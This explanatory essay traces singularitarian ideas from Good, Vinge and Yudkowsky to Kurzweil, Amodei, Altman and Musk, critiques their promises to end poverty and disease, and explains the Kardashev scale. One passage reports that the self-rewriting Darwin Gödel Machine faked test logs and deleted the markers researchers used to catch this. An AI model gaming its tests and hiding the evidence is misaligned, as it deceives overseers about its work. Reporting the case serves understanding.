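# Superintelligence as a cure for poverty, hunger and disease, and the Kardashev scale as its measure

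## The singularity, superintelligence and the Kardashev scale

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. His definition leaves open what such an intellect would run on, whether it would be conscious and what goals it would have. The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence drives change faster than people can control or foresee. Singularitarians think the singularity is possible and, with prudent guidance, desirable, and many of them expect it to end poverty, hunger and disease. Some also expect machines to command the energy of a whole planet or a star. They measure this progress on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the power they use. A Soviet astronomer drew up the scale in 1964 to help his colleagues look for signals from space.

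### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

Irving John Good, a British statistician and wartime codebreaker, gave talks on machine intelligence in 1962 and 1963. He finished a written version in April 1963 and amended it in May 1964, according to his own note, which flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces. It appeared in 1965 as *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good opened the paper by claiming that the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine.

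1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones in their turn, and so on. The result is an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.
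5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make.

By definition, a machine that outdoes every human being at every intellectual task also outdoes the best computer designers. But the definition doesn't establish that each machine will go on to design a better one. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but it follows only if each generation can improve on the last by a worthwhile margin. Suppose the second machine gains a certain amount of ability over the first, the third gains half that amount over the second, and each later gain is half the one before. The gains never stop, but their sum never exceeds twice the first gain. If each gain is at least as large as the one before, ability grows without limit, and if the generations also arrive at ever shorter intervals, "explosion" is a fair word for it. The argument doesn't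 establish which case holds, because that depends on how hard the next improvement is to find.

Good wrote that the machine would be the last necessary invention only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". *All quotes from Irving John Good's* on organism.earth ends the sentence just before this condition, which makes his promise read as unconditional.

He also thought someone would probably build the machine within the twentieth century, which did not happen. His prediction about hardware was more accurate. He expected an ultraintelligent machine to be "ultraparallel", carrying out many operations at once, even if computers became a million times faster than the brain. The chips that run today's neural networks work this way.

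### What Vinge added

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction writer, gave the event its usual name, the singularity. In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally, for instance by going to infinity. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) used the word for the moment when greater-than-human intelligence takes over driving progress. He thought the old models of the future would fail beyond that point.

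Vinge was not the first to use the term. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had recalled a conversation with John von Neumann in the 1950s about accelerating technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. But Vinge thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and without it he foresaw only a glut of technical riches that society would never properly absorb. So in his usage, material plenty alone would not be a singularity.

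Good had written about a machine. Vinge described four routes to superhuman intelligence:

- computers might "wake up";
- large networks might do so together with their users;
- links between people and computers might become so close that the users themselves counted as superhuman;
- biologists might improve the human brain.

All but the last depend largely on better hardware, and he based his dates mainly on its steady improvement. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, a window that is still open. If he was wrong, he expected hardware performance to begin leveling off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design of ever more complex chips. Processor clock speeds did stall in the middle of that decade, but total computing power kept rising, so the leveling off he described has not happened.

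Vinge disagreed with Good about control. He wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. He also did not think governments could prevent its arrival, even if all of them feared it, because each advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage and a ban would only ensure that someone else got there first. In arguing from competition, he took for granted that rivals could not make an agreement hold.

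Vinge's essay also distinguished faster minds from better ones. He used the term "weakly superhuman" for a humanlike mind that ran a million times faster. A strongly superhuman mind would be better in kind. As an illustration, he suggested that a dog's mind might never reach a human insight, even if it ran at enormous speed for a thousand years of its own time. The distinction matters if machines are to solve problems that people have failed to solve. Faster minds would bring forward discoveries that people would have made eventually, but discoveries beyond human reach would require a strongly superhuman mind. Vinge admitted it was hard to say anything precise about such a mind.

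### From a forecast to a cause

Vinge was uneasy about his forecast and confessed that he would sometimes have felt more comfortable watching these events from a thousand years away. The people who turned the forecast into a cause came mostly from the Extropians, a circle of technological optimists who wanted to overcome human limits and live indefinitely. One of them, Mark Plus, coined "singularitarian" in 1991 for a person who believes in the concept of a singularity. When More (2001), the founder of the circle, updated its glossary, he mentioned the word among the obvious terms he had yet to add.

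Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young American writer on artificial intelligence, asked Plus for the word "singularitarian" and gave it a narrower sense. In April 1999, *LIST* (Yudkowsky, 1999) announced a mailing list for singularitarians, with subscriptions subject to approval. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000), which appeared on 1 January 2000, defined a singularitarian as someone who believes that the technological creation of greater-than-human intelligence is desirable "and who works to that end".

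The second half of that definition separates a singularitarian from a forecaster. Someone who is certain that a singularity is coming but dreads it or is indifferent to it does not qualify. Yudkowsky wrote that the key word is "act". He rated commitment at roughly 25 per cent for helping when a chance turns up, 50 per cent for looking for chances, and 80 per cent for planning to create them.

Activism was one of four principles that he treated as part of the definition of a singularitarian. Another, which he named after the Singularity itself, concerned the vision that inspires the activist. A third required the Singularity to be a natural event triggered by technology, which excluded anyone who hoped to bring it about by ritual or confused it with a religious apocalypse. The fourth, globalism, required willingness to share whatever fate befalls the rest of humanity, though it did not require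 altruism. Someone who wants to be the first to transfer her mind to a computer and leave everyone else behind is pursuing a singularity but is not a singularitarian, just as someone who wants liberty only for himself is not a libertarian. Globalism connects the movement to hopes for the world's poor and sick as well as for its own members.

The movement did not settle what that fate would look like. By Yudkowsky's account, some members expected a "relatively weak" singularity, in which much faster economic progress eliminates poverty and hunger, while others expected the mass of the planet to become computers. He thought the difference should hardly affect how either group directed its efforts. That may be right for activists who have already decided that any singularity is worth having, but it is less convincing for an outsider judging whether these hopes are realistic, because evidence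 that machines could speed up economic growth does not show that they could rebuild a planet.

The movement was enthusiastic before it became cautious. The *Principles* said humanity's best chance of survival was to create the singularity as fast as possible, partly because Yudkowsky feared a war fought with molecular machines if superintelligence did not come first. *The Plan to Singularity*, another of his early documents, set 2010 as the target date. He co-founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000 to pursue the goal, but within eight months he had begun to doubt that a highly intelligent machine would also be benevolent. His work shifted from building powerful machines to making them "friendly".

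The word's meaning has also broadened again. steven0461, Trenor and Kaj_Sotala note in *Singularitarianism*, an entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, that later writers have used the word without Yudkowsky's principles. The best known is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* applied it to anyone who understands the singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life, whether or not they do anything about it. Kurzweil expects the singularity around 2045.

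### Kardashev's three types

Soviet radio astronomers had begun to listen for signals from other civilisations, and while Good was revising his paper, the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev was working out what they should listen for. His 1964 paper, *Transmission of Information by Extraterrestrial Civilizations*, sorted possible senders by how much power they could use.

A radio signal sent in all directions weakens with the square of the distance, so a sender with a hundred times the power can reach an equally sensitive receiver ten times as far away. Kardashev's Type I civilisation was close to the technological level of Earth in his day and used about 4×10¹² watts. Type II used about 4×10²⁶ watts, the entire output of the Sun, and Type III used about 4×10³⁷ watts, the output of a galaxy of some hundred billion stars. Type II has 10¹⁴ times the power of Type I, so if both put the same share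 into a transmitter, Type II could be detected ten million times as far away.

Kardashev thought that within two decades astronomers could build antennas of 100,000 square metres, large enough to detect signals from Type II and III civilizations. He suggested pointing them at the centre of the Milky Way and at nearby galaxies such as Andromeda. He also named two newly discovered radio sources as candidates. One of them, CTA-102, turned out to be a quasar, the bright core of a distant galaxy.

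Kardashev also estimated that if human power use kept growing by 1 per cent a year, it would match the Sun's output in about 3,200 years and the galaxy's in about 5,800. He made these extrapolations only to show that the higher types were plausible things to search for. SpaceX and others now use his scale as a target for humanity, though he did not propose it as one.

A Type II civilisation would need some way to capture its star's light. The usual proposal is a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors that would orbit the star and together capture much of its output. It is named after the physicist Freeman Dyson, who suggested in 1960 that astronomers look for the infrared glow such collectors would give off as they shed heat.

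### Sagan's formula and humanity's place on the scale

Most people now learn that a Type I civilisation commands all the energy of its planet. That was not Kardashev's definition. On his figures the Earth of 1964 was roughly a Type I civilisation already, with nothing between it and the next type but a gap of fourteen powers of ten. The American astronomer Carl Sagan filled the gap in 1973 with a continuous index:

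K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

P is the civilisation's power use in watts, and log₁₀ P is the exponent to which 10 must be raised to give P. A power of 10¹⁶ watts gives K = 1, 10²⁶ gives K = 2 and 10³⁶ gives K = 3. Humanity now uses about 2×10¹³ watts. Its logarithm is 13.3; subtracting 6 leaves 7.3, and dividing by 10 gives K ≈ 0.73.

Put through the same formula, Kardashev's own figures come out like this:

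| Type | Kardashev's power (1964) | Its value on Sagan's index | Sagan's power for the type |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 4×10¹² W | 0.66 | 10¹⁶ W |
| II | 4×10²⁶ W | 2.06 | 10²⁶ W |
| III | 4×10³⁷ W | 3.16 | 10³⁶ W |

Because the index is logarithmic, small differences in K represent large differences in power. Multiplying P by ten adds 0.1 to K anywhere on the scale. Humanity's power use has grown fivefold since Kardashev wrote, raising K from 0.66 to 0.73. Reaching Type I, a further 0.27 up the scale, would take another 500-fold increase, and going from Type I to Type II would take a ten-billionfold increase.

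The second decimal place is not very reliable. In *The Search for Technosignatures*, a review of the traces alien technology might leave, Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026) put human power consumption in 2021 at 19.6×10¹² watts, almost exactly the figure above, but calculated K ≈ 0.67. They set K = 2 at the Sun's output of about 3.8×10²⁶ watts, whereas Sagan used a round 10²⁶. That difference alone lowers every value by about 0.06. Other published versions of the scale place humanity between 0.55 and 0.76.

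The phrase "all the energy of a planet" is no more precise. If it means all the sunlight that falls on the Earth, the figure is about 1.7×10¹⁷ watts, seventeen times Sagan's threshold for Type I. Vidal and colleagues also extrapolated the growth in energy use since 1975 and estimated that humanity would reach Type I around 2500. On their version of the scale, this requires energy use to grow by roughly 1.6 per cent a year for nearly five centuries. They call projections to Type II and beyond even more speculative.

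K measures only total power, so two civilisations with the same K could differ completely in how they distribute it or how much they get done with each watt. In 1998 the cosmologist John Barrow proposed ranking civilisations by the smallest things they can manipulate, from everyday objects down through genes, molecules and atoms to the structure of space and time. By that standard a society could advance a long way without using much more energy. Vidal and colleagues doubt this would happen in practice, because work at the smallest scales, as in particle accelerators, takes a great deal of energy, and greater efficiency tends to raise total energy use. Still, a cure for malaria would leave K almost unchanged, while a thousandfold rise in power that went entirely into computers would raise K by 0.3 without feeding anyone.

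### Artificial intelligence in October 2026

Nobody has yet shown a machine that meets Bostrom's definition, but the strongest systems now do work that recently required specialists. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which the company began to release in September, scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of advanced mathematics problems. The best score on an earlier version of that tier was about 5 per cent in July 2025, as QbitAI (September 2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* AI systems have also begun to help design their successors. Anthropic (September 2026), in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, estimated that its Claude models led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February; the company used its own models to make the ratings. People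 disagree about whether this is the start of Good's explosion. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (September 2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". Ramez Naam (September 2026), in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, interpreted the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents questions from two unpublished research papers; the agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Epoch AI (September 2026), in a data insight on its index of AI capabilities, found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. That is fast, but the rate has so far held roughly steady, whereas in an explosion it should keep climbing.

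## The case that superintelligence would end poverty, hunger and disease

A machine that can improve itself would mean little to someone with malaria unless malaria is the kind of problem that intelligence can solve. Singularitarians think it is, and they think the same about hunger and poverty. At its strongest, their reasoning goes like this:

1. Poverty, hunger and disease persist because ending them takes more intelligence than people can supply.
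2. Engineers can manufacture intelligence, copy it and improve it.
3. Enough intelligence would yield technologies that cure disease and make goods nearly free.
4. Therefore, enough manufactured intelligence would end poverty, hunger and disease.

The conclusion does not quite follow, because a cure ends a disease only if sick people receive it, and cheap bread ends hunger only if hungry people can afford it. The argument also depends on the machines, or whoever controls them, using their abilities for this purpose. Only some of its defenders state these conditions.

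### What the premises rest on

The claim that the world is short of intelligence has a strong form and a weak one. In the strong form, a lack of intelligence is the only obstacle. Kurzweil (2005) came close to this in *The Singularity Is Near*. He recalled the Tom Swift Jr. novels he discovered at eight, in which a young inventor thinks up ideas in his basement laboratory that save his friends and often the human race. Kurzweil wrote that he still believes the moral of those stories, that every problem, including the great social ones, can be solved by an idea that people can find. He added that they then need to put the idea into practice, which may take more than intelligence.

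In the weak form of the argument, intelligence is one of several scarce ingredients, and more of it would greatly speed up progress. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) offers evidence from biology. A very small number of researchers make most of the discoveries that move the field, and often the same people make several. CRISPR, a tool for editing genes, comes from an immune defence in bacteria that biologists had known about since the 1980s, yet 25 years passed before anyone realised that it could edit genes in general. Amodei guessed that hundreds of such discoveries are waiting for someone clever enough to make the connection. CRISPR is a good example, but it looks stronger in hindsight, because people remember the connection that worked and forget the many plausible ones that led nowhere. The weak form is much easier to believe than the strong one, but it supports only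 the conclusion that machines would help.

The most secure part of the argument is that engineers can copy intelligence. A human scientist takes more than twenty years to raise and train, whereas a trained AI model is a file that can be copied. Amodei expected that the computers used to train one powerful model could afterwards run millions of copies of it, each working at ten to a hundred times human speed. A million copies at ten times human speed would do the work of ten million people, more than the roughly nine million full-time researchers UNESCO counted worldwide in 2018. This comparison overstates what the copies could do, because they would probably share the same blind spots.

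Improvement is less certain than copying. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky identified the key issue in Good's argument as the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much additional intelligence a machine gains by using what it has to improve itself. A system that improves itself against a score can also raise the score without getting better at the task, as an early experiment showed. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a program that rewrites its own code and keeps the versions that score well on tests. Fortune (2025) reported that it sometimes faked test logs. When the researchers tried to stop this, it became less common, but in some cases the program removed the markers they were using to detect the faking. They caught it because they could see every change to the code.

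The claim that intelligence would yield cures and cheap goods rests partly on history. Better medicine and crops, which came from people's ideas, saved millions of lives in the twentieth century. The claim also rests on physics, since no known physical law requires anyone to die of cancer. But this shows only that a cure is possible, and finding one may still take centuries.

### Yudkowsky's essay of 1996

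Yudkowsky published "Staring into the Singularity" at seventeen, a few months after reading a sentence of Vinge's about the singularity. He recalled in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* that when he read that one sentence, he knew how he would spend the rest of his life. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites*, announced the essay as an attempt to convey how incomprehensible beings smarter than people would be. It also offered an interim meaning of life, which was to reach the singularity as fast as possible.

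In a text he updated in 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that problems are hard only relative to a given level of intelligence, and that a large enough increase in intelligence would make every problem obvious. He wrote that he had had enough of disease, old age and world hunger, along with dictatorships and torture chambers, and that people could now end them. The original version may be lost, since a reader commenting on *Timeline of major Eliezer Yudkowsky publications* could find none older than the 2000 update.

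This is the strongest form of the claim that the world is short of intelligence, and it is false. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine whether any given computer program will eventually stop, and a cleverer machine would not change that. Other problems persist even though people know how to solve them. The person who runs a torture chamber, for example, usually knows how to close it. Still, many problems in medicine may well be of the kind Yudkowsky described.

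Ten days after the announcement, Yudkowsky (1996) gave a short version of his timetable in *Nanotechnology* to someone who had praised nanotechnology in a magazine interview. Computers double in power every eighteen months, he argued. Once they do the research themselves, each doubling still takes eighteen months of their own working time, which pass twice as fast after each doubling. The first doubling therefore takes eighteen months, the next nine, the next four and a half, and so on. These intervals add up to thirty-six months, so by his reckoning computers' power becomes infinite three years after they match human researchers.

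To estimate when the singularity would happen, he assumed that the brain performs 10¹⁷ operations a second and that computers at the time performed 10¹². Closing that 100,000-fold gap would take about seventeen doublings, or 25 years. Adding three more years puts the singularity at roughly 2025.

Yudkowsky told his correspondent in the same message that these arguments were "actually totally implausible". He noted that bacteria that kept doubling would outweigh the world in four days, which never happens, but added that bacteria can't think. The fastest supercomputers passed 10¹⁷ operations a second by 2018, a little ahead of his schedule, but computing power did not become infinite three years later. A computer as fast as a brain can't necessarily do research, and one that can still has to wait for factories to make the next chip.

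He has since abandoned the timetable. On his website, Yudkowsky wrote that the kind of singularity he works on has little to do with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, and he dismissed everything he had written up to 2002 as obsolete. His doubts about a superintelligence's benevolence grew, and in a 2025 book with Nate Soares he argued that building one with anything like present methods would kill everyone. He still accepts most of what the premises claim about such a machine's abilities, but he rejects the conclusion because of the goals it would have.

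### Kurzweil's three revolutions

Kurzweil expected the transformation to come from three overlapping revolutions, in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. He did not match each revolution to just one of poverty, hunger and disease.

Kurzweil applied genetics to both disease and hunger. He proposed to treat heart disease, cancer and ageing by switching off harmful genes, inserting useful ones and growing replacement cells. He saw ageing as a set of separate faults, such as mutations, cell loss and the build-up of waste inside and between cells, and thought doctors might learn to repair each one. To address hunger, he proposed using cloning to grow meat from animal muscle cells in factories, which would take far less land and feed than raising animals.

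His main answer to poverty is nanotechnology, in which machines would build products from individual molecules, following a design held in software. Raw materials such as carbon are cheap, and the machines could make more of themselves, so almost any object would cost little more than its materials, its energy and the information in its design. Nanotechnology would also provide robots the size of blood cells to patrol the body and repair it.

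Kurzweil used "robotics" mainly to mean artificial intelligence at or above the human level. It would supply the intelligence to design the medicines and the molecular factories, rather than cure any ill directly.

Kurzweil's three revolutions have advanced at very different rates. Regulators approved the first CRISPR treatment, for inherited blood disorders, in late 2023. Companies have sold small amounts of meat grown from cells, but at prices hungry people can't afford. Molecular manufacturing, the technology that was supposed to end poverty, has made the least progress. Kurzweil expected it in the 2020s, but nobody has built a general-purpose molecular factory. Artificial intelligence has come closest to his schedule.

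Kurzweil also responded to the fear that only the rich would benefit. He argued that new technologies start out expensive and work badly, but become cheap by the time they work well. Mobile phones fit this pattern. In his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he kept his dates of 2029 for human-level artificial intelligence and 2045 for the singularity.

### Amodei's compressed century

Amodei wrote about "powerful AI" rather than a singularity. He meant a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work alone for weeks and to direct laboratory equipment through a computer. Millions of copies running at once would amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer, and he asked what would happen in the five to ten years afterwards.

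His central forecast is a "compressed 21st century", in which biology and medicine make 50 to 100 years of progress in those five to ten years. He estimated that about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of all progress in biology. He guessed, from his experience as a biologist, that powerful AI would raise the rate of such discoveries at least tenfold. He was very sceptical of a hundred years' progress in a single year, because cells, animals and patients take time to respond.

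From it he drew a list of what people might expect:

- reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease;
- a fall of 95 per cent or more in both cases of cancer and deaths from it;
- prevention of most genetic disease, and cures for most people who already have one;
- prevention of Alzheimer's disease, though perhaps not the reversal of existing damage;
- cures for most mental illness;
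- a human lifespan of about 150 years.

He warned that the details would almost certainly be wrong. His forecast for cancer is more optimistic than the trend he based it on. He wrote that death rates have fallen by about 2 per cent a year, so people are on track to eliminate most cancer this century. At that rate, deaths would fall by about 87 per cent in a hundred years and by 95 per cent in nearly 150.

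The forecast of a 150-year lifespan is weaker still. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the twentieth century, and Amodei extended the trend by one more doubling. But much of the earlier rise came from fewer children dying, which raises the average without making the longest lives longer, so it is little evidence that doctors can slow ageing. He acknowledged the difference and said he was relying on the trend anyway.

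He distinguished inventing a cure from delivering it in poor countries. Malaria is hard to eradicate partly because health workers must treat people each time they catch it, and a single-dose vaccine would make the work much simpler. Releasing altered mosquitoes that cannot carry the disease would be simpler still, since nobody would have to reach millions of patients. He thought perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. He also hoped for a second Green Revolution to reduce hunger, like the one in which better seeds and fertilisers raised harvests in the twentieth century.

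Amodei was less confident about poverty. His "dream scenario" was for developing economies to grow by 20 per cent a year, half from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. At that rate, he wrote, sub-Saharan Africa would reach China's present income per head in five to ten years. The best precedent is the growth of roughly 10 per cent a year that several East Asian economies sustained late in the last century.

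An economy growing at 20 per cent a year is 2.5 times as large after five years and 6.2 times as large after ten. Amodei's starting figure of $2,000 a head would rise to about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, still short of China's income of about $13,000. The region's population also grows by about 2.5 per cent a year, so income per head would take nearly twelve years to reach China's level. Amodei added that much of the rest of the developing world would overtake the present income of the United States, about $75,000. Only countries that already have about $12,000 a head could do that in ten years. Mexico could, but India, at under $3,000, would fall far short.

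Amodei's doubts were more about people than arithmetic. He pointed to corruption, weak institutions and governments that might not want an AI's advice, and he thought an economy was too complex for any machine to plan. He expected those who were behind not to catch up fully, at least in the first few years.

He has since become more pessimistic about work, though not about medicine. In May 2025 he told the news site Axios that cancer might be cured and the economy might grow by 10 per cent a year while a fifth of people had no job. That forecast matters for poverty because most people escape it by earning a wage. In January 2026 he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the dangers of powerful AI, and in September he called on the industry to slow down.

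### Altman and robots that build robots

In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that the takeoff had already started. He named intelligence and energy as the two things that have limited human progress, and he expected both to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. With those two and good governance, he wrote, people could in theory have anything else. He mentioned good governance in parentheses, although it is the hardest of the three to achieve.

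Altman also described how goods might become nearly free. Suppose people build the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way. If those robots can then run the entire supply chain, from digging and refining minerals to driving trucks and running factories, they can build more robots, which can in turn build chip factories and data centres. The result depends heavily on how quickly the fleet doubles, which Altman did not specify. In ten years, a million robots would become about a billion if the fleet doubled every year, but only four million if it doubled every five years.

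Automating the whole supply chain matters because every price includes wages paid by suppliers. Suppose a chair sells for $100, and the factory spends $40 on wages, $10 on energy and $50 on timber, machines and other supplies. If every supplier divides its costs in the same way, that $50 covers $20 of wages, $5 of energy and $25 of further supplies, and so on back through the chain. In total, wages make up 40 + 20 + 10 + … = $80 of the price, and energy makes up the other $20. Robots in the chair factory alone could save at most $40, while robots at every stage, from the forest onwards, could save $80. If they also built the power stations and solar panels, energy would become cheaper too.

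This simple case leaves out rent and profit, which robots would not remove. Land in central Mumbai would be as scarce as before, and the robots' owners could charge more than the chair cost to make. Any work that robots cannot do also limits the savings. If people still earned a fifth of the original wages, the chair would cost $36. Manufactured goods could therefore be nearly free in a fully automated economy with strong competition, but not everything a poor family needs would be.

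Altman applied the same reasoning to intelligence. Once robots build the data centres, he argued, the cost of intelligence should fall towards the cost of the electricity. He put the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours, so at ten cents per kilowatt-hour a dollar buys the electricity for about 29,000 queries. But a search for a new drug would take far more computing than a typical chatbot query. In his September 2025 post *Abundant Intelligence*, Altman imagined that ten gigawatts of computing power might be enough to find a cure for cancer or to tutor every student on Earth, and that a world short of computers would have to choose between them. He proposed building more, but for now people still have to ration computing power.

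### Hassabis and Musk on abundance

Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. He told *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that AI might help to end all disease, perhaps within about a decade. He said that designing a drug takes years and that AI might cut this to months or even weeks. That estimate covers only design, and a new drug must still go through trials in patients.

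Hassabis also foresees "radical abundance", meaning an end to scarcity. In an interview with *The Guardian* in August 2025, he suggested that the change could be ten times as big as the Industrial Revolution and perhaps ten times as fast. He treats sharing the gains fairly as a separate problem that AI may not solve, calling it a political question and saying that people would have to make sure it happened.

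Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, makes the largest promises. Hilotin (2026) reported in *Elon Musk* that he predicted an "age of abundance" with a "universal high income" at the White House on 29 September 2026. Musk said that with robots and superintelligence, everyone in the world could have better medical care than anyone in the room had, himself included. Artificial intelligence would make the diagnoses, and humanoid robots such as Tesla's Optimus would eventually perform surgery. Hilotin noted that the forecast depends on several breakthroughs at once, including robots cheap and reliable enough for mass use, far more automated manufacturing and plentiful energy.

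Musk went further at the annual conference of the investment firm Baron Capital, saying that anyone could wish for a castle and the superintelligence could make it "as a side project". He also promised everyone an "extremely high income". IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Predicts AI and Humanoid Robots Will Eliminate Scarcity* noted that his quoted remarks gave no date, no level of income and no way of paying for it. The castle is a poor example of abundance because, even if robots supplied the stone and labour, each of eight billion castles would need its own plot of land.

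His promises have grown over time. In 2023 he told Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, that AI would bring a universal high income, and more recently he has suggested that money might matter less. He has a commercial interest in the forecast because Tesla intends to sell the robots that this future would need. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis have a similar interest because they all run companies that sell AI. Amodei raised this conflict of interest himself and gave it as one reason he had said so little about the benefits before.

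### Where the versions disagree

The disagreement over speed is about what happens once machines match people. In Yudkowsky's early timetable, everything after that point took three years. Amodei argued that laboratories and factories would keep superior intelligence from transforming the world in seconds or days, but he still expected most diseases to be overcome within a decade. Altman described progress as a smooth curve that always looks steep ahead and flat behind, and he thought that living through it would feel manageable. If Amodei is right about timing, many adults who have a slowly progressing disease today would live to see a cure, while Kurzweil's date of 2045 would come too late for many of them.

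They also disagree about how much people must do. Kurzweil relied mainly on falling prices, and in 1996 Yudkowsky thought that reaching the singularity was the only worthwhile task. Altman argued that developers must first make sure that AI systems reliably pursue what people want over the long term, and then make superintelligence cheap and keep any one person, company or country from controlling too much of it. Amodei asked the most of others, calling for a huge effort from governments, charities and AI companies. He wrote that it would be a "terrible moral failure" if AI enriched the developed world and did little for the rest.

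They also promise different things to different people. Musk promises everyone an income and better medical care than the best available today. Altman promises wide access to superintelligence, which is worth most to people who already have electricity, an internet connection and some means of acting on advice. If Amodei is right that half of the health benefits will reach the poorest countries within a decade, people there will still be dying of diseases that doctors elsewhere can cure.

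## The Kardashev scale as a goal for machine intelligence

Elon Musk promises medical care and high incomes, and he also wants humanity to capture a growing share of the Sun's energy and use it for artificial intelligence. He describes this as climbing the Kardashev scale. Kardashev intended the scale for radio astronomers, but in 2026 Musk's company SpaceX used it in documents for its regulator and investors.

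### How a search tool became a ladder

Kardashev claimed only that a Type II civilisation would be easier to detect than a Type I, not that it would be wiser or better off. Sagan's formula made it easier to think of the scale as a ladder because it placed humanity below Type I.

Other writers then changed what the types meant. The futurist José Luis Cordeiro, in *The “Energularity”*, an essay from about 2011, quotes the American aerospace engineer Robert Zubrin, who in 1999 adopted Kardashev's scheme "in slightly altered form". Zubrin defined a Type I civilisation as one with full mastery of its planet's resources, and a Type II civilisation as one that has mastered its solar system. Mastery is less precise than a figure in watts, since a society could manage its farmland, seas and minerals very well with a modest supply of power, or badly while using 10¹⁶ watts. Zubrin thought humanity was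 already approaching a mature Type I status, although by Sagan's measure it still needed several hundred times as much power. He wrote that the challenge now was to move on to Type II, which he compared with humanity's journey out of Africa.

The physicist Michio Kaku added a forecast that humanity would reach Type I in one or two centuries. He also listed the engines each type might use, from chemical rockets at Type 0 to antimatter drives at Type II. Kardashev had no Type 0. The label makes sense only if the types are successive stages, as a name for a civilisation that has yet to reach the first. Cordeiro attributes to Kardashev the view that humanity is still at Type 0, but Kardashev put the Earth of 1964 close to Type I.

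### Cordeiro's "Energularity"

Cordeiro called the time when humanity becomes a Type I civilisation the "Energularity", a name modelled on the singularity. He placed it alongside the technological singularity and the "Methuselarity", the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey's word for the point when medicine begins to raise people's life expectancy by more than a year every year.

His argument starts from the history of fuels. Americans moved from wood to coal, then oil, then gas, and he thought each transition had come faster than the last. He expected a worldwide electricity network, the "Enernet", to make power abundant and nearly free, much as the internet did for information. People would then use far more energy, which he considered fundamental to raising living standards everywhere.

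The comparison with the singularity is loose. In Good's argument, each machine designs a better one, but Cordeiro described no equivalent mechanism for energy and relied mainly on exponential trends. A quantity that grows by the same percentage every year does not start growing differently when it passes 10¹⁶ watts or any other level.

Cordeiro thought humanity could reach Type I in about a century. By his figures, the world used 16×10¹² watts in 2010, so it would have to use 625 times as much by the early 2100s. Power use grew only about fivefold in the sixty years after Kardashev's paper. Cordeiro also gave a second threshold for Type I, all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, which is nearly 11,000 times the power people used in 2010.

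Cordeiro's best example of abundance is artificial light. The economist William Nordhaus calculated how long people had to work to pay for a given amount of it, from wood fires to electric lamps, and found that its real price had fallen about ten-thousandfold. But much of that fall came from better lamps, which give more light for the same energy, so people gained this abundance largely without climbing the scale. Cordeiro also quoted Lewis Strauss, who ran the United States Atomic Energy Commission in the 1950s and predicted electricity "too cheap to meter", though electricity is still metered. In the same passage, Strauss expected famine to become a matter of history and people to live far longer. Singularitarians now expect much the same from superintelligence.

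### From intelligence to energy and back

People who connect the Kardashev scale with machine intelligence usually expect a superintelligence to give humanity, or itself, control of a planet's or a star's energy. They also usually expect more energy to produce more intelligence.

Superintelligence might be expected to bring more energy because no known law of physics forbids a Dyson swarm, and the obstacles are in engineering. Someone has to design the collectors, mine the material, build and launch the collectors in enormous numbers, and keep them from colliding. A superintelligence would be far better than people at engineering, and robots could do the work. But intelligence helps most with the design. Even with a perfect design, the builders would still have to do all the mining and hauling with whatever power they had captured so far. The argument also assumes that somebody wants the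 swarm and that nobody able to stop it objects.

Musk claimed that energy brings intelligence when he spoke to the staff of xAI, his AI company. According to Gizmodo, he said that factories on the Moon could build AI satellites, and that an electromagnetic launcher called a mass driver could send them into space without rockets. People could then capture a millionth of the Sun's energy, later a thousandth, and perhaps eventually a few per cent. Treating available energy as a measure of intelligence, he added that it was difficult to imagine "what an intelligence of that scale would think about".

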